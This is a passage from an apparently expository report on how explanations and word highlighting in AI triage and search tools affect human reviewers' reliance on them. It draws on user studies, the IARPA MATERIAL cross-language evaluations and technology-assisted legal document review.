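accuracy = 0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *b*) = 0.725.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *b* = 0.74, and then *a* = 0.79. Participants accepted about 74% of the wrong verdicts and 79% of the correct ones, and Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference in this condition. The highlights were faithful, except that they didn't show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review. Their faithfulness evidently did little to help people notice the classifier's mistakes.

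Numbers can mislead in a similar way. Participants followed the classifier more often when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was right "5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect. A triage screen might therefore do better to state that about 7 in every 100 flagged items are relevant than to give a precision of 7.4%.

Copying the classifier was a good strategy for the hotel reviews, because people alone did no better than chance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing items on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their crowd workers, about 100 per condition, judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. In one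 condition, workers saw the model's verdict and confidence. In others, they also saw highlights in the reviews or short written arguments for the test questions.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the model's verdict and confidence raised their accuracy to 89%, higher than people or the model achieved alone. When they also saw highlighted words, their accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the verdict raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

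Another design in the study highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlighting phrases picked by hand by a researcher, rather than by LIME, made no significant difference either.

Book reviews were an exception, with highlights improving accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the model less. This is only thin evidence that the visibility of an error matters more than the quality of the highlight, because each person saw just eight wrong verdicts in 50 reviews.

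### Explanations that persuade when they are false

Written explanations can have a larger effect. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowd workers claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Each of the five conditions had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got right and on those it got wrong.

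| What participants saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| The verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, participants who saw it without the passages accepted it 65% of the time and did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When the screen also showed the passages with keywords highlighted, and the explanations cited them, acceptance of wrong verdicts fell to 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing arguments for both answers reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but also removed much of the benefit of correct ones.

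Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), but explanations took them 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for passages. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points on claims that ChatGPT got right and lowered it by 19 points on claims it got wrong. If these differences held, passages would give better accuracy whenever the machine was right less than about 70% of the time (19/27).

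In the invented queue of 1,079 flagged messages, only 7.4% of flags are right. Analysts would soon learn to doubt a machine that is wrong so often, so the rates from this experiment wouldn't carry over. Even so, an average from an experiment where most of the advice was correct is a poor guide to a queue where most flags are false.

Newer models can also persuade people of false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for it or against it. Across several leading models, arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it, although a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Because the researchers told the models which side to argue, the experiments show how persuasive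 fluent text can be, but they don't measure how often a triage tool would mislead an analyst.

### Misreading the colours

Highlights can also mislead people who are trying to read them correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed lay readers sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The readers had no advice to accept or reject, so the studies measured how they interpreted the colours, not overreliance.

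In the first study, 50 participants rated words in English reviews. In the second, 25 participants rated words in German sentences. Both studies used random colours. A third, with 60 participants, used integrated gradients on English reviews. In the first study, the depth of colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should, but irrelevant features of the words also changed them.

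Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. In the first, rated importance rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that it rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. If a tool gives "visa" and "shipment" the same shade, an analyst may therefore take "shipment" to be more important. A word's position in the sentence affected the ratings only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with SHAP scores on Wikipedia text.

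Participants' own opinions affected their ratings too. In the first study, they rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than the colours indicated. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would matter. An auditor who reads highlights this way could overlook a model's reliance on unexpected features such as punctuation.

Showing importance as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length. Bars might suit a short list of the top words but would be awkward in a long report.

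### When checking is cheap

Some highlights reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice have often decided that checking it isn't worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't check it.

Five studies with 731 participants used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. In the first study, 340 people had to choose the correct one of four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw the AI's path to that exit in colour, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path visibly crossed a wall. Showing the path made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which were hard to solve without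 help. In the later studies, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

This account can be written as an inequality. A reader will check the advice if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*,

where *c* is the effort of checking, *p* the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would expose the error, and *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice. Suppose that a reader expects one suggestion in five to be wrong and that each wrong acceptance costs ten minutes of later work. A check that exposes every error is worth up to two minutes. A check that exposes only one error in ten is worth 12 seconds.

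Most of the results fit the view that an explanation reduces overreliance when it lets people catch an error with much less effort than it takes to do the task alone. Following a coloured line to a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. With the hotel reviews, studying the coloured words could not show whether the writer had stayed at the hotel. A beer review took only about 17 seconds to judge, so highlights could save little effort. ChatGPT's explanations were quick to read, but checking one meant reading ten passages averaging 188 words each. Participants who had both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, longer than those who had only the passages.

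Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the path would also help in medium mazes, but it didn't. Their account doesn't specify how much effort an explanation has to save, so it is easier to explain results with it than to predict them. The mazes also made errors unusually obvious, because a wrong path could go through a wall. A triage tool highlights words that are in the message whether its flag is right or wrong, so the analyst gets no comparably obvious sign of an error.

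More recent work on citations supports part of the account. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that places supporting and contradicting excerpts beside each claim in an AI-generated answer and opens the source at the right passage. Fifteen students, all experienced readers of academic papers, spent ten minutes checking one claim with this screen and ten minutes checking another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the sources. They then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 when students had used the new screen and 2.87 when they had used the chatbot.

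In Kambhamettu and colleagues' experiment, people understood the evidence better when it took less effort to reach. But the experiment didn't compare correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't show whether easier checking reduces overreliance. All 15 participants opened excerpts that directly supported a claim, but only seven opened those that directly contradicted it. If a triage tool puts the evidence against a flag behind an extra click, few analysts may look at it.

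It matters to a reviewer whether a highlight can be checked, apart from whether it is faithful. In the invented email about valves, a highlight on the device with a link to the earlier intelligence reports would give the analyst something to verify. An equally faithful highlight on "shipment" would not, because nobody can look up whether the model gave a word the right weight.

### Crowd workers, students and analysts

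None of these participants were intelligence analysts. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) compared experts with novices at Quizbowl, a quiz in which the question appears word by word and players can interrupt to answer. A search program supplied ten guesses with scores, passages that supported its top guess, and highlights on the words that linked the question to those passages. Players saw random combinations of these three aids. The analysis covered 1,983 answers from 30 experienced players and 600 from 30 crowd workers.

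Without help, the crowd workers interrupted much later than the experts. With help, they interrupted at about the same point but were less accurate. They trusted the program too much early in the question, while the experts were better at ignoring bad guesses. Highlights were the most useful single aid for the experts, and supporting passages were for the crowd workers. Feng and Boyd-Graber measured when players answered and whether they were right, not how often they accepted a wrong guess, so their results can't be compared directly with the 65% in Si and colleagues' experiment.

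The experts' knowledge of the questions' subjects probably explains part of this difference, but they also competed against one another, while each crowd worker played alone. An analyst who has followed one procurement network for years may resemble the experts when reading that network's messages, and the crowd workers when covering for a colleague on another desk.

Analysts may overrely on the machine less than lay participants do because they have more at stake. Lai and Tan paid participants 5 cents per review and 2 cents more for a correct answer, whereas an analyst who makes a mistake may miss a weapons shipment. Higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance in the maze tasks.

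Other differences between the experiments and an analyst's work could increase reliance on a wrong machine. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they had been right, and one person stopped following the model after two wrong answers. An analyst rarely finds out that a discarded message was important, and so has less chance to learn when the tool is unreliable. An analyst may also have a thousand flags to get through, instead of 20 or 50, which leaves less time to check each one.

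The findings about how people read colours seem more likely to carry over, since they depend partly on the size of a coloured patch and not on knowledge of the subject. This is also an untested guess. Schuff and colleagues urge other researchers to check the findings with their own users.

### An unmarked "not"

A highlight could draw attention away from the words that make a message innocent. Suppose the watch-listed sender in the centrifuge example writes, "The centrifuge shipment is not leaving tomorrow. The hospital cancelled its order." The linear classifier from the section on scoring words has no weight for "not", "hospital" or "cancelled". It scores this message 2.7, higher than the original message's 1.9, because "invoice" is missing. With a display threshold of 1.0, the tool colours "centrifuge" and "shipment". A hurried analyst may read only those two words and pass the message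 on.

The more serious mistake is the reverse, in which harmless coloured words lead the analyst to discard a relevant message.

The evidence that highlighting can lead readers to overlook the rest of a text is indirect. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that starts positively and ends negatively, and argue that readers could stop at a highlighted opening and miss the ending. In their pilot study, the machine's wrong verdicts did less harm when the screen highlighted evidence for both sides, which fits this argument. However, the researchers didn't measure where participants looked or whether they missed the ending.

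Schuff and colleagues found that readers tend to underrate short words, so colouring the "not" might not be enough. This is an inference, since they didn't study negation specifically.

In one Quizbowl question, the program correctly guessed Copernicus, but three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. The highlighted evidence said that the preface to his book "was not actually by him", which agreed with the question. The experts seem to have noticed the "not" and been misled by it, and Feng and Boyd-Graber think the wording may have confused them. The example shows that people may reject good advice when the evidence looks wrong at first sight, though one question can't show how common this is.

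An agency could test directly whether highlights make analysts miss negations. It could prepare each message in two versions, one with the negation and one without, and show each version to some analysts with highlights and to others without. If highlights do make analysts miss negations, those who see highlights will give the two versions more similar verdicts than those who don't.

### Decisions that become training labels

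Many triage systems learn from reviewers' decisions, so if highlights influence those decisions, they also influence the next classifier. For example, an analyst might accept a false flag because "centrifuge" looks alarming in dark red. The system then records the message as relevant, and training on it raises the weight of "centrifuge". The new classifier flags more harmless messages that contain the word and highlights it in an even darker red.

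Rare targets make this problem worse. Suppose reviewers of the invented queue, which has 80 relevant and 999 irrelevant messages, make the following decisions (also invented) with and without highlights.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages accepted | 76 | 72 |
| Irrelevant messages accepted | 50 | 100 |
| Share of "relevant" labels that are wrong | 40% | 58% |
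| Precision according to the labels | 12% | 16% |

With highlights, reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the false flags, compared with 65% in Si and colleagues' experiment. Yet more than half of the messages that the next classifier treats as relevant are irrelevant. The agency's own statistics would hide the damage, because the reviewers' additional errors would make the system appear more precise. The labels put its precision at 16%, when it is really 7.4%.

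Experiments support only the first step of this loop, that explanations can make people accept more wrong advice. None of these experiments retrained a model on its participants' decisions, so the later steps are inferred. The loop might also be weak in practice. If analysts correct their labels when a lead comes to nothing, many of the errors will disappear before the next round of training.

An agency can guard against the loop by hiding the highlights on a random tenth of the queue. Reviewers would still mislabel some of those messages, but not because of the colours. Comparing how often reviewers accept messages with and without highlights would also show whether the colours change their decisions. One batch is too small for this comparison, because a tenth of the invented queue is 108 messages, of which about eight are relevant. The agency would have to combine results from many batches,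 and have someone with more time recheck a sample from both groups to find out which decisions were right.

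## Evaluations on foreign-language speech and text

Participants in the experiments so far could check a highlight against the original text. A reviewer who doesn't know the language of an intercept has only a machine translation, often of a machine transcript, so a highlighted word may correspond to nothing that was said or written.

IARPA's MATERIAL programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tested systems for searching foreign-language speech and text. Three teams, SCRIPTS, SARAL and FLAIR, built the systems, and people judged each result from its English summary alone. NIST designed and ran the evaluations.

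*What Set of Documents to Present to an Analyst?* (Schwartz, Makhoul and colleagues, 2020) describes the workflow behind this design. Judges who see only English try to remove the false alarms, and a bilingual analyst gets the documents that remain. If a judge wrongly rejects a document, the analyst never sees it.

The languages in the IARPA MATERIAL program included Somali, Swahili, Pashto, Kazakh and Georgian, which have little training data. The final phase covered Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. For each, NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021) aims to supply about 50 hours of audio and 800,000 words of translated text. It also bars teams from hiring native speakers to help build their systems.

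### From a recording to an English highlight

Suppose a caller says in Swahili, "Shehena inaondoka Alhamisi", which means "The shipment leaves on Thursday." The recording then goes through four steps. (The errors, probabilities and times in this example are invented.)

1. A speech recogniser converts the sound into Swahili text. It mistakes "shehena" (shipment) for "sherehe" (celebration).
2. Another program cuts the transcript into units of about a sentence.
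3. A translation system produces "The celebration leaves on Thursday."
4. The search compares the text with the query, and the summariser selects sentences and marks words in them.

The translation is a correct version of a wrong transcript. If the query is "shipment", a search of the English text finds nothing.

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues (2021), in *System for Cross-Language Information Processing, Translation and Summarization (SCRIPTS)*, report the results of the Columbia-led SCRIPTS team. The team's first Kazakh recogniser had a word error rate of 53.9% on broadcast speech. Adding web text, to model which words tend to follow each other, reduced this to 27.5%, and adding YouTube audio reduced it to 20.0%. At that rate, a three-word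 phrase would be transcribed correctly about half the time if errors were independent.

The word error rate counts every word equally, so it is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong. Errors in greetings do no harm in triage, but a recogniser that garbles names and goods is nearly useless for it, even if it gets every other word right.

Speech recognisers tend to cut recordings at pauses, often in the middle of a sentence. If a caller says "The shipment is not" and hesitates before "leaving on Thursday", the translator may receive the second part alone, and a summary could then quote it without the "not". McKeown and colleagues trained a program on film and television subtitles to move the breaks to better places. The program generally improved translation and search when there were enough subtitles to learn from, but there were too few for Pashto.

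### Tracing a highlight to the second of audio

A linguist can trace an English highlight back to the recording if the tool keeps track of which source word produced each English word, a mapping called word alignment. A program uses many sentences paired with their translations to estimate the probability *p*(*e*|*f*) that a foreign word *f* corresponds to an English word *e*. The tool can then link each English word in a summary to the source word most likely to have produced it.

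NIST required the recogniser's output to give a start time and duration for every word. In the example, a highlight on "Thursday" leads to "Alhamisi", which starts 12.6 seconds into the call and lasts half a second. A linguist can play that moment instead of the whole recording.

Swahili and English words don't always link one to one. The single Swahili word "inaondoka" becomes two words in English, "is leaving", and idioms often don't match word for word. An English word with no plausible source word may be part of an idiom, or the translator may have added it.

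A search system can also use the alignment probabilities directly, without choosing one translation. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, describe how SARAL, the team from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), did this. For speech, they used a confusion network, which lists the words the speaker may have said at each point and gives each a probability *p*(*f*). One of their estimates of how likely a sentence is to match an English word *e* is

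max [*p*(*e*|*f*) × *p*(*f*)],

taken over all the possible source words *f* in the sentence. Suppose the recogniser gives "sherehe" a probability of 0.6 and "shehena" 0.4, and that "shehena" corresponds to "shipment" with a probability of 0.7. The sentence then matches "shipment" with a probability of 0.28, even though the most likely transcript doesn't contain the word. In a similar test on Kazakh speech, McKeown and colleagues found that searching the alternatives as well as the best transcript raised mean average precision from 0.630 to 0.662. (This measure is 1 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one.)

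Better search can make highlighting worse, because the system may return a call based on a word that is missing from the summary the judge reads. For example, it may return a call because of "shehena" ("shipment") when the summary reads "The celebration leaves on Thursday." No highlighting of that summary can faithfully show why the call was flagged. The display would have to add something like "possibly 'shipment', at 11.3 seconds".

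Evidence can also be too thinly spread to show. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the probability that a document matches a query phrase as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability for sentence *i*. If each of 20 sentences has a 5% chance of containing the phrase, the document gets 64%. A summary made of the best few sentences would look like a mistake. MIL-BERT, which scores an item by its strongest passage, avoids this problem but misses scattered evidence.

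SARAL combined the alignment probabilities with the output of several translation systems and a neural network that compares English words with foreign sentences directly. That network mixes information between the words of a sentence, so the position in the foreign sentence that best matches "shipment" isn't necessarily the word for shipment. SARAL had the best search score in five of the six tests on Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian, with scores between 0.719 and 0.850 on the programme's main measure, which measured the search results before anyone read a summary.

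NIST also asked the teams to submit source-language evidence, meaning the information in the original document that their system had used to judge it relevant. It scheduled this exercise for Farsi and Kazakh. The plan specifies a file format for the evidence but no method for scoring it. To test whether the evidence was faithful, someone could have removed the submitted words from the document and rerun the search.

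McKeown and colleagues tried to make one of their models rely on the right source words. The model learned from pairs of translated sentences. In one pair, the English sentence contained "meeting" and "Copenhagen", and the Somali translation contained "shirka" (the meeting) and "copenhegan". From such pairs alone, a model could wrongly learn to match "copenhegan" with "meeting", because the two occur together. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreeing with word-alignment probabilities, which pushed the model towards "shirka". This method, which they call rationale training, raised mean average precision on the final Swahili test sets from 0.160 to 0.227 for text and from 0.131 to 0.177 for speech.

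These gains don't show that the model chose the right sentences, because it can rank a document correctly while giving the wrong sentence a high score. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) explains that MATERIAL's relevance judgments cover only whole documents, so the researchers had to combine the sentence scores into document scores to test them.

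### What the MATERIAL score rewards

For each query, the score is

1 − (miss rate + β × false-alarm rate).

The miss rate is the share of relevant items that the system fails to return, and the false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant items that it returns. The constant β sets the weight given to false alarms. A perfect system scores 1, a system that returns nothing scores 0, and one that returns too many irrelevant items scores below 0. NIST averages the score over the queries, then calculates it again after the judges have read the summaries.

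In an invented example, a collection has 10 relevant and 10,000 irrelevant items. The system returns 8 of the relevant items and 30 of the irrelevant ones. The judges then reject 1 of the 8 relevant items and 20 of the 30 irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant items | Irrelevant items | Score with β = 40 | Score with β = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 8 | 30 | 0.68 | −1.0 |
| Left after judging | 7 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

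The judges nearly doubled precision, from 21% to 41%, but with β at 40 their work lowered the score. Losing one relevant item lowered it by 0.1, while removing 20 false alarms raised it by only 0.08. Judges who accepted every summary without reading it would have kept the score at 0.68. A team could therefore score higher with summaries that made everything look relevant than with summaries that helped judges distinguish relevant items from false alarms.

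Under the formula, accepting a relevant item gains 1/10 and accepting an irrelevant one loses β/10,000. A judge should therefore accept an item if its chance of being relevant is above about 4% when β is 40, or above 37.5% when β is 600.

Results from Lithuanian and Bulgarian show the same effect. For these languages, judges rated each summary from 1 (definitely irrelevant) to 5 (definitely relevant), and the evaluators calculated the score with different cut-offs for acceptance. The score was highest, between 0.59 and 0.68, when ratings of 2 or higher counted as acceptance. It was between 0.43 and 0.49 when only a rating of 5 counted.

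In March 2021, NIST raised β from 40 to 600 for the judging stage of the Kazakh and Georgian evaluations and left it at 40 for the search stage. It wanted to encourage summaries that led judges to reject more false alarms while keeping the relevant items. It also added F1, which in the worked example rises from 0.33 to 0.52 after judging.

SCRIPTS's results for Kazakh show how much depends on this choice.

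| Kazakh | Search alone, β = 40 | After judging, β = 40 | After judging, β = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.432 |
| Speech | 0.702 | 0.721 | −0.135 |

(McKeown and colleagues head the last column "60", but the figures are only possible with 600, the value in NIST's plan.)

With β at 40, the judges seem to have added almost nothing. With β at 600, they helped a great deal because they rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms in speech. The judged speech results were still worse than returning nothing at all, but without the judges the score would have been roughly −1.9. To know whether its summaries are useful, an agency first has to decide how many false alarms it would read to avoid one miss. In the worked example, that number is 25 with β at 40 and fewer than two with β at 600.

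### When judges missed the query word

SCRIPTS built its summaries from whole sentences of the translation. In the first phase, it ranked the sentences of each document in three ways:

- by the similarity in meaning between the English query and the translated sentence
- by the similarity between a translation of the query and the original sentence
- by direct matches between the translated sentence and an expanded list of query words.

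A sentence received more points the higher it ranked on each list. The sentences with the highest totals went into the summary until it reached the word limit.

McKeown and colleagues tested these summaries with crowd workers and found that, without highlighting, the workers often labelled a summary "not relevant" even when the query appeared in it. This is some of the more direct evidence that highlighting helps people reading machine translation. But McKeown and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how much highlighting reduced it, and the workers weren't analysts.

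The team responded by marking exact matches in yellow. It coloured the words most similar to the first part of a query green and those most similar to the second part purple. It also listed query words that the translation didn't contain, and topic words to help workers with ambiguous terms.

These marks show where the translation matches the query. They don't show which evidence made the search return the item, and that evidence might have come from the original language. The list of missing words has the same limitation. In the Swahili example, it would include "shipment", and a judge could easily take this to mean that the caller never mentioned one.

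Even with highlighting, workers still missed the query word or couldn't tell whether it had the right meaning when a summary was badly worded. In the first three languages, which all had highlighted summaries, judges rejected around half or more of the relevant documents that the search had found.

| SCRIPTS summaries | Relevant items accepted | Irrelevant items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Tagalog and Somali (range) | 32–52% | 86–94% |
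| Farsi speech | 76.6% | 83.6% |
| Farsi text | 74.6% | 79.5% |
| Kazakh speech | 90.9% | 67.1% |
| Kazakh text | 86.5% | 72.8% |

By comparison, SUMMAC's analysts, who read summaries of English articles, accepted 56% of the relevant ones.

SCRIPTS changed its translation, search and summaries between these evaluations, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one change. Judges accepted more of the relevant items in Kazakh than in Farsi, but also more of the irrelevant ones. They were therefore more willing to accept items, which is the opposite of what NIST wanted when it raised β, and not clearly better at telling relevant from irrelevant.

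Judgments also differed between queries for a particular word or phrase and queries for a topic. For Kazakh speech, judges accepted 93.5% of the relevant items and rejected 56.5% of the irrelevant ones on word or phrase queries, compared with 79.2% and 82.0% on topic queries. A matching word highlighted in yellow may persuade judges even when the translation is wrong, whereas a topic often has no single word to highlight. This explanation is a guess, because the two kinds of query differ in other ways too.

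Judges disagreed most on the items that the majority got wrong. McKeown and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't trust the majority's label when disagreement is high. An agency with several English-only judges could therefore send disputed items to a bilingual analyst, whichever way the vote went.

### Inserting the missing word

The SCRIPTS team first assumed that its summaries omitted the relevant sentences. It later found that the summaries usually included those sentences, but that the translation used a different word in place of the query word. The team then tried retranslating one sentence of the summary, specifying which English word the translator should use.

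The University of Edinburgh built one such translator for the team. During training, source sentences usually came with a phrase of one to three words from the correct English translation, and the translator learned to include that phrase in its output. Because the phrase was always correct, the translator was never trained to leave out a wrong one.

McKeown and colleagues tested retranslation on query-document pairs whose original summary lacked the query word. The table shows how often crowd workers accepted the summaries before and after retranslation by the Edinburgh system.

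| Sample | Relevant accepted, before | Relevant accepted, after | Irrelevant accepted, before | Irrelevant accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh, no selection of documents | 63.7% | 87.0% | 34.4% | 80.2% |
| Kazakh, documents with strong evidence only | 60.9% | 77.1% | 36.5% | 47.7% |
| Georgian, documents with strong evidence only | 56.0% | 71.3% | 42.0% | 49.6% |

In the first sample, the system retranslated without checking whether the document was likely to be relevant. It often inserted the query word where the speaker or writer had used nothing like it, and workers reading the new summaries accepted four in five of the irrelevant documents. They had accepted relevant documents 29 percentage points more often than irrelevant ones before retranslation, but only 7 points more often afterwards.

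For the other two samples, a separate model first used the search scores to estimate whether each document was relevant, and the system retranslated only the likely ones. The difference then rose from 24 to 29 points for Kazakh and from 14 to 22 for Georgian. The improvement comes partly from the selection model, because an inserted query word signals to the judge that this model considered the document relevant. A judge who treats the word as independent evidence counts the system's estimate twice.

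SCRIPTS used the Edinburgh system for the final Georgian evaluation. For Kazakh it used automatic post-editing, in which a second program corrects a finished translation and can also insert a required word. In a separate English-to-German experiment, the researchers gave post-editing programs synonyms and antonyms of the correct terms to test whether the programs would insert them. One program inserted 7% of these words at first and 43% after extra training. Inserting supplied words is useful for technical vocabulary because a company can impose its own terms. In triage, however, someone who searches for "weapons" may receive a translation that contains the word because they searched for it.

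A designer can reduce this risk by showing the original translation beside the new one and saying that the query word came from retranslation. The tool should also show the retranslation only if a word in the source text has a reasonable probability of meaning "weapons".

### Text with no source

Speech recognisers and machine translators can also invent text unprompted. Many choose each word partly by what usually follows the words before it. When the audio is faint or the sentence is unusual, they may continue with likely words instead, and the result can be fluent but entirely wrong.

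To check that a quoted sentence was actually spoken, it has to be traced from the translation through the alignment to the transcript, and then to the recording. Searching the translation isn't enough, because an invented sentence appears there too. An invented passage may have no matching words in the transcript, or may be placed at a time when nobody was speaking. Neither sign is reliable, because good translations also add words and a speech recogniser can attach invented words to background noise.

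Better fluency may make invented content harder to notice. Clumsy wording is a sign that a translation may be poor, and a program that smooths the wording may leave the error in place. SCRIPTS experimented with such a program because badly worded summaries confused the crowd workers. The program rewrote awkward passages in short, simple phrases. To train it, the team translated newspaper articles into Somali, Swahili or Tagalog and back, and paired the results with well-written summaries of the originals. The program's summaries were more fluent, but the team didn't use it in the final system, largely for lack of training data.

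### Marking the uncertain words

A tool could restore the warning by marking words with low confidence scores, if the machine gave each word a score. McKeown and colleagues found that the average confidence for a set of recordings closely tracked its word error rate, rising as errors fell. They also used the average for each recording to detect whether it was in the expected language, with very good results. These findings are good evidence for warning the reader that a whole recording is poor, but weaker evidence for marking single words, because an average doesn't show which words are wrong.

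Suppose a transcript has 100 words, of which 20 are wrong, and a tool marks 70% of the wrong words and 10% of the correct ones (these rates are invented). The reader sees 22 marked words, of which 14 are wrong and 8 are correct. A reader who ignores every marked word and trusts the rest will discard 8 correct words and accept 6 wrong ones.

The confidence score also covers only transcription, not translation. When McKeown and colleagues improved their speech recogniser's confidence scores, search results hardly improved. They suggest that this is because uncertainty about the translation mattered more. If so, a display that marks only doubtful transcription would leave the larger source of error unmarked. A tool could multiply the transcription and translation probabilities, as SARAL did in its search, and use the alignment to attach the result to the English word.

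Even an accurate mark may not help someone who doesn't know the language. A Swahili speaker who sees a mark on "celebration" can play the recording and hear "shehena" (shipment), but a reader who doesn't know Swahili will learn nothing from the recording and can only accept the item, reject it or ask someone else. A mark is more useful if it comes with the alternative, such as "celebration, or possibly shipment", because the reader can then judge which fits the context. If the message is about something leaving on Thursday, "shipment" is more likely. But the alternative can also mislead, since a reader who is looking for shipments will be inclined to choose it.

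Showing the probability alongside the word could backfire, as stating an accuracy of 50% did in Lai and Tan's experiment. A reader who sees "shipment, 28%" may give the word more weight than a 28% probability justifies.

How the judge should act on that 28% depends on how serious the errors are. If a bilingual analyst has time to check many doubtful items, the judge should pass the call on. With the proportions in the worked example and β at 40, the threshold for accepting a call is about 4%. With β at 600, the threshold is 37.5%, and the judge should reject this call unless something else in the summary supports it. The mark on the word is the same in both cases, so a triage screen that shows uncertainty also has to show judges how much doubt is acceptable when passing an item on.

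## What legal document review has shown

The English-only judges in MATERIAL worked under a constant that set how many false alarms equalled one miss. In litigation, lawyers have to defend a similar choice in public. Each side may have to hand over the relevant ("responsive") documents it holds, and the other side can go to court if it thinks some are missing. This has produced a long record of how people check a classifier's work when a mistake can lose them the case. Little of that record involves highlights.

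### Training, ranking and stopping

In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers label some documents and a classifier learns from the labels and scores the rest. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, describes the process in unusual detail. Andrew Peck was a federal magistrate judge in New York, and the case concerned sex discrimination at MSL, a public relations firm that held about three million electronic documents. The plan went like this:

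1. Senior lawyers for MSL label a seed set, the first batch of training documents. It combines a random sample of 2,399 with documents found by keyword searches, including some 4,000 from the plaintiffs' own keywords.
2. The software learns from these labels and gives every document a score from 0 to 100.
3. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers label at least 500 more documents to see whether the software is still turning up new kinds of relevant material.
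4. The lawyers choose a cut-off score, and people review the documents above it.
5. The lawyers read another random sample of 2,399, this time from the documents that the software has discarded.

Continuous active learning, the method that Zhang, Cormack and colleagues simulated with single sentences, has no separate training stage. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking until the relevant documents run out. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, summarises a study that compared this method with two older ones on eight legal matters. Continuous active learning reached higher recall with less effort in all eight.

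Reviewers have to decide when to stop. MSL wanted to review and produce only the top 40,000 documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked below the cutoff. Lawyers can't rely on their own sense of when they have finished. In a well-known test by David Blair and M. E. Maron, skilled paralegals ran keyword searches until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Statistical estimates made partway through a review had problems too. ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012) quotes the report on the 2011 government-sponsored tests, which called for more accurate estimates of recall to support a decision that "enough is enough".

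### What a sample of the discards can prove

The number 2,399 comes from a standard formula for the size of a random sample,

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *e* is the margin of error and *p* is the share one expects to find. With a margin of two percentage points and *p* at 50%, the worst case, *n* is 2,401. A small correction for a collection of three million brings it down to 2,399.

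Suppose, with invented results, that lawyers review the top 100,000 of three million documents and find 60,000 relevant ones. They then read 2,399 of the 2.9 million discards and find 12 more. The estimates are

missed documents = 12/2,399 × 2,900,000 = about 14,500

recall = 60,000/(60,000 + 14,500) = 81%.

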